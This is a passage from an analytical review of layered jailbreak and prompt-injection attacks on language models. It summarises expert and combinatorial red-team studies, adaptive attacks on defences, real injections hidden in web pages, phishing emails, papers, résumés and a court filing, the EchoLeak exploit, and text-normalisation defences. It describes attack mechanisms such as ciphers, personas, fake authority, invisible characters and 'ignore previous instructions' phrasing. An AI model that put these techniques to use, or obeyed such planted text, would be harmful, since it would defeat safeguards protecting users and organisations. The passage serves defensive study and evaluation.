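The labels also apply to whole conversations. A student could use role play in the first message and persuasion in the third, so many of the combinations probably did not occur within a single prompt.

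The researchers also tested whether their list of techniques could help a detector. They gave GPT-5 the students' side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether each student was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the list and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had otherwise missed and missed 2 it had otherwise caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test included no harmless conversations, so the list may only have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation a jailbreak attempt.

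In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were about to make the model comply. On average, it identified 22% of the correct technique families without the list and 26% with it. So GPT-5 could often tell that a conversation was an attack, but could rarely tell which techniques the attack combined.

### How experts build attacks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that better safeguards push attackers towards more complicated prompts. All four researchers work at Anthropic and tested its models. They collected 28 jailbreaks. Twenty came from experienced outsiders, through red-teaming organisations or Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. Seven came from research papers and one from a social media post.

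Nineteen of the 28 rely on ciphers, which replace ordinary text with other symbols or words. The researchers list each jailbreak's mechanisms, such as encoding, a persona or a prompt injection. Eleven jailbreaks use one mechanism, twelve use two and five use three. Fourteen of the experts' 20 submissions combine mechanisms, compared with 2 of the 7 jailbreaks from research papers. Tests built only from published attacks may therefore contain too few layered prompts to represent what experienced attackers send.

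The categories are broad, so some prompts have more layers than were counted. One jailbreak listed only as an encoding also presents the request as a puzzle from a hacking contest.

Eight of the 28 also tell the model to disguise its reply. This extends the representation gap to the output, because the scanner has to decode the reply too.

### What complexity costs the attacker

An elaborate prompt can make a model answer badly even when it obeys. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues measured it by wrapping each jailbreak around harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. They asked every question in ten different ways, one of which told the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score. The table gives the share of correct answers without a jailbreak and the average with one, for the weakest and strongest models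 in the study:

| Test | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: plain | Opus 4.6: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

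Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its plain score, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference comes from how well the models can decode. Opus 4.5, another of the stronger models, could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues found the same kind of interference in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most advanced jailbreaks cause practically no loss. That is true of some jailbreaks, but Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its score on the cloning questions. Its overall average obscures this because its loss on the other four tests averaged only 3.5%.

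The loss also grew when the model had to act over many steps. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse carried out biology research tasks using software tools. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by an average of 40%. The researchers had told the model to keep using the cipher throughout, and it often slipped back into plain text, so a better-designed attack might lower the score less. Still, an attacker can't assume that a prompt that works for single questions will also work for a long task.

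The researchers tested whether complexity itself causes the loss by measuring how much text each jailbreak added. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The pattern held among ciphers and among the other jailbreaks. Length is only a rough measure of layering, though, because a single cipher that replaces each letter with a whole word makes a prompt much longer without adding a second technique.

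Zhu and colleagues then tested the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the scanners that protect its stronger models. The scanner examined each prompt together with the model's reply. Most jailbreaks had a pass rate near zero. Some complex ciphers reached 52% to 92%, but they reduced the model's capability by about a third. A fake government exercise, which combined a prompt injection with a persona, reached 84% on two of the three protected models and reduced capability by 10% to 14%.

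The best result against this scanner came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which has only one listed mechanism but did better than attacks that stacked several. An automated search optimises a string of text that misleads the scanner when the attacker places it before the request. The attack achieved a pass rate of 92% to 100% and reduced the models' scores by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore the added text and answer the question, which it could not do with a cipher.

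Neither test measured the attack success rate. A garbled reply or a refusal gives the scanner little to block, so an attack that fails on the model can get a high pass rate. The capability scores come from harmless questions, which the models had no reason to refuse. The ciphers with high pass rates may therefore be less useful to an attacker than they appear from either the pass rates or the capability scores.

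### Attacks assembled from interchangeable parts

Expert submissions contain whatever the experts happened to combine. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from a fixed set of parts, most of them from public sources, so that they could compare many combinations. They did the work for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

The set has 67 parts with four roles. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work alone, for example by presenting it as the missing chapter of a technical document. The 21 augmentations add support, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented examples of the model complying. The 17 transformations change the form of the text by encoding it or turning it into an image. The other six are follow-ups, fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

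Each attack used one core strategy, any compatible augmentations and, optionally, one transformation and one follow-up. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one transformation because chaining them tends to produce prompts that the model can't read. Even with this limit, there are more than 100 million possible attacks.

The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Testing all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million queries, so they worked in stages:

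1. They tried every attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it succeeded on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

The first stage took 240,000 queries. It probably filtered out few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass about 97% of the time.

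The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain, for the models that were each company's latest in July 2026:

| Model | Random attacks (1,000) | Expert attacks (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks either. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher.

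Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models where they found none, they calculate that finding one would probably cost at least $14,200 in each domain, if any exists among these combinations. An attacker without their software would face different costs, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

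The expert succeeded far more often than random search, mainly by relying on a small number of effective parts. Many of the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 share the same parts, so they are not 385 separate weaknesses. The expert also did best where random search did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert therefore seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than uncovered new ones.

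Because the attacks combined parts at random, the researchers could compare the success rates of attacks with and without a given part, which a collection of winning prompts does not allow. The five parts that the expert favoured most strongly all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. Some parts helped across models and domains, and others helped or hurt depending on the case.

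This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what a layer contributes, but it only averages over everything else in the prompt. A persona that helps one core strategy and ruins another could appear to have no effect. Measuring synergy would require comparing each pair with each of its parts alone.

The researchers attacked each company's complete service, so the success rates don't separate attacks that a scanner blocked from attacks that the model refused. The zero success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence about their safeguards as a whole.

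On 600 replies that people had also labelled, the automated evaluator that scored the replies missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. If it missed successes at random, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

In biology, the evaluator missed a third of the successes. If its errors were random, even a perfect attack would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. Ten expert attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the errors can't be entirely random. They still weaken the evidence of safety from random search, which found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are less doubtful, because people found no successful attacks in a random sample of 200 replies from two of the companies' earlier models.

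The evaluator checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality caused by a jailbreak, disappears as models improve. The tax remained on the cloning questions and the long research tasks, so some of the successful attacks may have produced poor advice.

Timm and colleagues derive a Minimal Standard for Safeguards from this work, under which no known or easily discoverable combination of the parts should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They say developers can meet this minimum with defences that other companies have already described and deployed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it in July 2026. A model that meets the standard could still be vulnerable to other techniques, and the standard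 does not cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

### The coverage problem

The 1,000 random attacks were at most 0.001% of the possible combinations. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all the attacks would work. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so nearly that many attacks could still work after a clean result, and an attacker needs only one.

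Random sampling also covers small combinations much better than large ones. There are 23 × 17 = 391 ways to pair a core strategy with a transformation, so 1,000 attacks can include most of them. Adding one of six follow-ups raises the number of combinations to 2,346. Each attack uses only one of these, so 1,000 attacks miss at least 1,346.

Smaller sets of techniques cause the same difficulty. Bugnot and colleagues tested twelve techniques in 132 ordered pairs, and the same twelve make 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered triples. With 520 requests and three models, the pairs need 132 × 520 × 3 = 205,920 queries and the triples need about 2.06 million, not counting the work of writing the prompts and scoring the replies. These totals assume one wording of each technique. With five, the pairs alone would need more than 5 million queries.

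Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. One solution is a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For twelve techniques, a tester could plan six prompts and put each technique into a different set of four. There are 15 such sets, which is enough for twelve techniques. Any two sets share at least two prompts, so every pair of techniques occurs together. Because no two sets are the same, each technique in a pair also occurs without the other. A seventh prompt with no techniques provides a baseline.

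The tester can cover both orders of every pair by building each of the six layered prompts a second time with the techniques in reverse order. The full plan then has 13 prompts per request instead of 132.

This plan could miss harmful pairs because each prompt contains eight techniques on average. Covering arrays suit software because a fault that two settings cause together will often appear whatever the other settings are. In a prompt, the other techniques may erase one of the pair or confuse the model so much that it can't find the request. The attack would then fail, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the pair is harmless.

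Limiting each prompt to three techniques reduces this risk. The tester then needs 24 prompts to cover all the pairs, or 48 to cover both orders. The table compares the plans:

| Plan for 12 techniques | Prompts per request | Queries for 520 requests and 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Each technique alone | 12 | 18,720 |
| Covering array, about eight techniques per prompt | 13 | 20,280 |
| Covering plan, three techniques per prompt | 48 | 74,880 |
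| Every ordered pair | 132 | 205,920 |
| Every ordered triple | 1,320 | 2,059,200 |

The 48-prompt plan needs about a third as many queries as testing every pair separately. It includes every pair of techniques but not every triple, so it can miss an attack that needs three particular layers. In some prompts, a third technique comes between the two the tester wants to study, which could change how they interact. When a prompt succeeds, the tester also has to remove layers one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These limits make a covering plan a poor way to measure synergy, though it is still a good way to search for weaknesses.

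Plans of this kind don't cover techniques missing from the list. They also don't cover the many possible wordings of each technique unless the tester adds them as further choices, which increases the number of prompts.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Even a well-chosen fixed set of prompts tests a defence only against attacks that its designers could have anticipated. An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and revises the prompt until it succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

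Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, try to keep the model focused on the user's task. Spotlighting, which LLMail-Inject also used, marks the untrusted text, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of assistants that use software tools, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. After an automated search adapted the attacks, the success rate rose above 95% for both defences.

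A third defence, RPO, adds a protective instruction that its designers optimised against a set of known jailbreaks. This gave it little protection from new attacks, and two kinds of adaptive search achieved success rates of 98% and 96% against it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants eventually succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching, but these counts don't show which defence is stronger, because they depend on how many attempts people made against each.

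Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests comes from persistence alone. If each new prompt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 of them has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of succeeding at least once, without learning anything from the failures. Real attempts aren't independent, and a search that learns from the replies should need fewer, but the example shows why a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can keep trying. One defence that doesn't depend on interpreting the prompt is to limit or investigate accounts that send a long series of failed attacks, though an attacker can get round this by practising on another copy of the same system.

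The adaptive attacks didn't need unusual forms of disguise. For defences based on added instructions, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and without it. They print two prompts that succeeded against these defences, both in readable English. One presents the request as part of a thriller, and the other imitates an official access notice and claims that the attacker's task has to come first. Each combines a cover with a reason to comply, so both fit the definition of a layered prompt, but the search selected them because they worked, not because they had several layers.

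Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing large amounts of computation, choosing the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and, in some tests, using access to the model's internal workings. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, so the success rates don't indicate how many resources a real attack would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the tests differed between defences.

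They also tested every defence in isolation. An attacker facing several defences has to find one prompt that defeats all of them, and may not be able to tell which one blocked a failed attempt. That should slow adaptation but may not make it impractical. Boundary Point Jailbreaking adapts to a scanner that Anthropic uses in its commercial service, in front of models that also have safety training. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks of this kind because of their cost, so the absence of universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is no evidence of how well those models would withstand such attacks.

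## Layered prompts found in real use

Attackers use layered prompts outside tests, but most of the real attacks researchers have found are simpler than the ones red-teamers build. An attack prompt on a website or in an email is evidence only that someone attempted an attack. The attack works only if a model obeys it, and it does harm only if there is also a victim. The main published surveys consist almost entirely of attempts.

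### Instructions planted on web pages

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, surveys injections that people had placed on websites for AI systems to read. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The report lists 22 techniques in two groups.

Ten of the 22 techniques are delivery methods, which determine where the text sits in the page and whether a visitor can see it. Attackers may shrink the text to zero size, match its color to the background, or store it in code that the browser doesn't display. Unit 42 says attackers used all 22, but its only example of one delivery method, placing instructions in a web address, appears to be another group's demonstration.

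Unit 42 calls the other twelve jailbreak methods. However, nine of them change only the surface of the text, with encodings, lookalike letters or fragments, so they act mainly on scanners. The remaining three are repeating a command in several languages, imitating the syntax of structured data, and social engineering, which covers false authority, urgency and role play. The table gives the three most common entries in each part of the survey:

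| | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Visible plain text (37.8%) | Text stored as an attribute in the page's code (19.8%) | Text the browser is told not to display (16.9%) |
| Jailbreak method | Social engineering (85.2%) | Imitation data syntax (7.0%) | Several languages (2.1%) |
| Purpose | Irrelevant output (28.6%) | Destroying data (14.2%) | Getting past AI content moderation (9.5%) |

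The nine surface changes therefore account for the remaining 5.7% of the jailbreak methods. Obfuscation was the most successful category against Wang's simulated filters, but it is rare in Unit 42's data. Many of the prompt writers may not have expected a scanner. One page contains a request for the word "cabbage" five million times, and Unit 42 classes such requests as playful or protective. It rates severity by the action requested, so a hidden comment with an instruction for the model to delete its database counts as critical whether or not any model would obey. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages behind the percentages.

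It also describes twelve cases individually. Eleven use social engineering as their only jailbreak method, and one adds imitation data syntax. Most of the twelve also hide the text from visitors, but that doesn't help against a scanner that receives the page's raw code. If hiding is left out for that reason, only one of the twelve is clearly layered.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for another security company, Forcepoint, describes ten injections on live websites and calls one of them multi-layered. That injection contains a string that imitates an internal Anthropic control code, tags that imitate a system prompt, and a request for a standard refusal. Sewani counts three deceptions, but the request is the payload, so the prompt uses two techniques. At least one other injection is also layered, because it puts an order inside imitation system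 tags and justifies it as a security assessment.

Sewani says attacks of this kind end in a real action, but documents only the text on the pages, not an AI agent carrying it out. Both companies' lists include a website with text asking visiting agents to send $5,000, so adding their cases together would count it twice.

### The page with 24 injection attempts

Unit 42's most elaborate case is a scam page selling military-style glasses, with a fake discount and fake comments. An AI system that reviews advertisements should reject it, but hidden text on the page claims that new instructions have replaced the reviewer's old ones and that a compliance team has already checked the advertisement.

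Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on this page and describes them as a consistent prompt delivered in many ways. The attackers labelled their methods as numbered layers in the page's code, but in true layering the techniques depend on one another, so removing one weakens or breaks the attack. These copies are redundant, so if the reviewer's software discards one, another may survive. The attackers probably couldn't know whether the reviewer would receive the raw code, the displayed text or a screenshot, and the various hiding places suit different formats.

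Some of the individual attempts are layered in this sense. In one, a script stores the instruction encoded, decodes it after a delay and places it outside the visible page. The encoding hides the instruction from a scanner that checks only the original code, and a scanner that waits only briefly for the page to load may finish before the instruction appears. Because the script does the decoding, the model can receive plain text. This avoids the problem Wei and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't decode the encoded requests.

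Redundancy also affects the pass rate differently from layering. Suppose a program removes every copy it recognises and sends the rest of the page to the reviewer. If each of 24 copies has an independent 20% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.8²⁴ ≈ 99.5%. Wang's formula, without its bonus, applies here.

If the scanner instead rejects the whole page when it detects any copy, all 24 must go undetected. Even if each copy went undetected 95% of the time, the page would get through only 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29% of the time. Extra copies therefore hurt the attack when software rejects pages, although they help when it only cleans them.

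About 24% of the pages in Unit 42's survey contained more than one injected prompt. This doesn't measure layering either, because the prompts on a page may all use the same technique, and even a single prompt can combine several.

Unit 42 calls the scam page the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review in its headline, but acknowledges in the text that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer. The page is good evidence that attackers combine techniques, but not that the combination succeeds.

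### Phishing emails written for two readers

A phishing email has to deceive a person and, increasingly, get past an AI scanner. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. A fake cloud-storage renewal notice contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, set in font size zero. A fake health insurance announcement contained a calm scene from a romance novel, in text almost the same colour as the background.

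The padding gives the scanner evidence that the email is harmless, which can undermine joint scoring. In the earlier example, three weak signals gave odds of 64 to 999, or 6%, and the scanner blocked anything above 1%. If the padding makes the email resemble text that is ten times as common in harmless mail as in malicious mail, the odds fall to 6.4 to 999, or 0.6%, and the email passes. A scanner can avoid this by ignoring text that the recipient can't see, or by treating hidden text as a warning sign. Harmless code had a similar diluting role in Cloudflare's experiment, which began with malicious scripts found in use.

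Bertiger and Wescott call the padding indirect prompt injection, although it contains no instructions and doesn't try to replace the scanner's task. The padding is a single evasion technique added to an ordinary scam. They report that the attacks familiar from headlines, which give orders to ignore previous instructions, make up less than 1% of what they see.

Sublime caught both emails, using signals such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a first-time sender. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, though he could imagine a situation where it would. He had observed a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. Sublime may not know about emails that its scanner missed, so Wescott's statement doesn't prove that padding fails.

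Sublime later found a more clearly layered email. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign to steal passwords through fake shared documents. The email gives the recipient a deadline, and its link passes through a Google address before it reaches the attackers' site. A genuine but unrelated email thread appears below a long blank space, which makes the message look like business correspondence. The email also contains text that imitates data about the user's browser tabs, written in the first person as if an AI assistant were describing its own work.

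Scholten and Filar interpret the last text as an attempt to make an AI scanner adopt the attacker's account as its own reasoning. That is plausible, but the text contains no instruction to classify the email as safe. They suggest that part of it could instead be a tracking marker. The attackers might also have pasted in material from an AI assistant by accident. The other layers are easier to interpret, since the Google address could mislead a link checker and the borrowed thread could mislead a scanner that judges context. Sublime flagged these emails too, and the article reports no stolen passwords.

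The layers in an earlier email have a more obvious purpose. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, analysed by the security company StrongestLayer. Its hidden text contains irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse language detection, which could disrupt a simple scanner. For AI judges, the text also includes an instruction to classify the email as benign and supports it by describing the email as a standard invoice notification.

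### Manuscripts

Some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers for the AI tools that reviewers use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an audit from July 2025 that found 18 such preprints, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists the prompts. In ten papers, the hidden text tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and write a positive review. In three others, it recommends accepting the paper and gives flattering reasons. Apart from being invisible to people, these prompts mostly use one technique.

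One longer prompt dictates which strengths to praise and has the review include a request for slight clarification about code availability. A review with one minor criticism would look more believable than pure praise, so this instruction could help hide the manipulation from an editor.

An audit of preprints can't establish whether any reviewer's model followed the hidden prompts, but controlled tests provide evidence that such prompts can work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden instructions have raised ratings and reduced the number of reported weaknesses in several AI review systems. The same survey cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points, so an author may be able to influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything.

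### Résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector first looks for text that a person couldn't see, then uses a language model to judge whether that text is an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Manual checks on part of the data suggest that 86% of the flags are correct, which would mean about 1,750 genuine cases.

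More than 90% of the flagged résumés don't fit the usual definition of prompt injection, because their hidden text contained lists of skills, invented experience or similar material but no instructions to the model. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment, probably to influence keyword searches. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

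A language model sorted these instructions by technique and labelled about 60% as combined attacks, which is roughly 80 résumés, or 0.04% of the total. Even this may overstate how many are layered, because the boundary between combined and single-technique attacks is doubtful. The paper's example of a combined attack tells the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the applicant. Its example of a single technique also tells the model to ignore its instructions, but praises the applicant instead of requesting a recommendation. None of the prompts contained the unnatural text that automated searches often produce.

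General-purpose scanners did badly on these résumés. In a test set of 10,000, including 100 with confirmed hidden content, PromptGuard caught 5% of the attacks and PromptArmor caught 7%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but it flagged almost every résumé. The test favoured Zhang and colleagues' own detectors, because they used those detectors to choose the 100 attacks. Still, their explanation for the scanners' poor results is convincing. A hidden list of skills has the same wording as an honest one, so a scanner that receives only the extracted text has little to detect.

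Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text affected hiring. They suggest that fake qualifications may be more reliable than instructions because many systems sort résumés into fields before scoring them. *ResumeShield* (2026) presents this hypothesis as something the study reported. It also cites separate controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few cheated, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

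According to the abstract of the résumé study, the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the longer of its two datasets, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, but fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cases are still increasing in the other dataset, because the number of résumés is growing faster than the rate is falling.

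### A court filing

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden instructions, in tiny white letters, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's decision. According to a passage of the ruling quoted by Techdirt, he repeated the text under the heading and at the end, a form of redundancy that uses one trick several times.

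*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the judge in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* found that the hidden text affected no decision, because nobody at the court reviews filings with AI. The judge considered the attempt an abuse anyway and, on 6 August, withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. The plaintiff, who kept hiding messages after the court warned him, said he had been auditing the court's AI systems, but the judge didn't believe him.

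According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a court employee noticed the hidden text because of odd spacing. The article also describes an informal test by the news site 404 Media, which gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT opposed the motion and, when asked, answered that it had noticed the hidden instructions and ignored them. One test on one model is weak evidence of how an opposing lawyer's tools might respond, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate.

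Courts elsewhere do use AI tools. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the judge cited a May 2026 Brazilian decision sanctioning lawyers for hiding similar text to manipulate a labour court's AI docketing tool.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a layered attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant that can search a user's work emails and documents. An outsider could send an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal information, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security discovered the vulnerability and disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

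Several safeguards failed in sequence. A classifier for detecting prompt injections let the email through. A filter for removing links to outside websites from Copilot's replies then missed the link that carried the data. Finally, a browser rule that restricts the sources of a page's content failed to stop the data from leaving.

The attack was layered in the strict sense because each part got past a different safeguard and was useless without the others. A link that the output filter missed would have achieved nothing if the classifier had blocked the email. Two of the three safeguards acted after the model had processed the email, but neither checked whether the information should leave the company.

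Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, and said it knew of no affected customers. Researchers showed that EchoLeak worked, but there is no confirmed harm from it.

### What the searches could miss

Sewani found Forcepoint's ten cases by searching for four stock phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions or text addressed to a language model. A prompt that encoded those phrases, or used a believable story instead, would not appear in the results, so the search can't show how common disguised prompts are.

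It also produces false positives, because security researchers quote the same phrases when they explain attacks. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses. Sewani acknowledges this problem and says investigators have to check whether the text is hidden and whether it gives an order or quotes one.

Searching for a method of hiding text instead of a specific phrase creates other errors. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters that can hide prompts. The first version of its search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, the search mainly found finance-themed phishing in which attackers used the characters to evade filters, not to give instructions to a model.

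Even a broad survey can greatly understate how common obfuscation is if its detector recognises plain prompts more easily. Suppose 700 of 1,000 injections are plain and 300 are encoded. A detector that finds 80% of the plain ones and 10% of the encoded ones will report 560 and 30, so encoded prompts will appear to be about 5% of the total instead of 30%. Unit 42 doesn't explain how it detected the pages in its survey, so readers can't tell how much this effect lowered the 5.7% share for surface changes.

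Real attacks may also be plain because plain attacks are enough, or because the people writing them are joking. Most of the expert submissions that Zhu and colleagues collected were layered, but those experts were attacking well-defended models. A job applicant who doesn't know which software will process a résumé can't adapt the résumé's text to that software's scanner.

A random sample of unflagged material would help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither of their two detectors had flagged, and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 1,800 résumés. That is more than twice the roughly 720 genuine cases the detectors found in the same group. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 unflagged résumés and find none with hidden text.

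## Tests of defences that look beyond single signals

Developers can improve a scanner by changing the text it receives, the context it can use or what it checks for. They can also train the model to resist more attacks, or limit what it can do once an attack has worked. Some of these defences have been tested in large red-team exercises, while for others a company has described its method but published no success rates.

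### Cleaning the text before scanning it

Normalisation software converts text to a standard form, which narrows the gap between how the scanner and the model represent it. The software removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and decodes any encoding it recognises. For a web page or PDF, it also identifies which text a person could see.

The invisible characters include Unicode tags, which began as markers for the language of a text, according to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Attackers can use them to write invisible messages. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack that hid such a message in a genuine set of security instructions that users could install for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In the hidden message, the attacker instructed Claude to run a command of their choice.

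The software has to clean both the scanner's and the model's copies of the text. If it cleans only the scanner's copy, it removes the payload before the scan, but the model still receives the payload.

Some of the clearest measurements come from tests of programs that detect AI-written text, because people use the same character tricks to mislead them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), inserting invisible characters made one detector wrongly label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Removing the characters cut this rate to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents exactly.

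Imitation letters are harder to handle because the usual method, NFKC, merges variant forms of one character but doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), an attack with imitation letters succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. A table of common look-alikes reduced this to 2%.

A longer table for replacing imitation letters can do worse than a short one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list. The full list replaced 98% of the imitation letters, against 62% for the short table, but it didn't restore detection and made four of nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. Tables that convert Cyrillic to Latin would also garble ordinary Russian text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that removing every zero-width character can break Indic scripts,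 which use some of them to join letters. Much of the harm from careless cleaning therefore falls on people who don't write in English.

Scanners need a separate decoding step to catch encoded text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) lists what a scanner for AI payment agents could detect without a decoder. The scanner caught lookalike letters, invisible characters and instructions in six other languages, but it missed two common encodings and only partly caught payloads split between fields. The paper didn't test nested encodings. To catch those, a scanner would have to decode the text, scan the result and repeat until decoding no longer changed the text.

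Documents need a different comparison, between the text they display and the text that software extracts from them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that the two can differ, and that a malicious font can even make the displayed letters differ from the stored ones. *PhantomLint* (2025) detects such differences by comparing the extracted text with the letters it recognises in an image of the same page. This took an average of 43.75 seconds per document on 119 real, short CVs. A survey of web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), waited 30 seconds for each page to load before checking for text that was too small, too faint or covered by something else. A recruiter who processes applications overnight could accept such delays, but a chatbot's users probably wouldn't.

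Cleaning text also removes evidence of an attack, because a disguise is itself suspicious. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends scanning both the raw and the cleaned text and raising an alert when cleaning removes certain characters. In *BrowseSafe++*, detectors missed different attacks depending on the form in which they received a web page, which supports scanning more than one version.

The strongest objection to normalisation is that it changes only the form of a text. It leaves a believable story or a plea unchanged, and it can't interpret a riddle. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that attackers can also ask the model to encode its reply, which cleaning the prompt doesn't address.

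### Judging the prompt and the reply together

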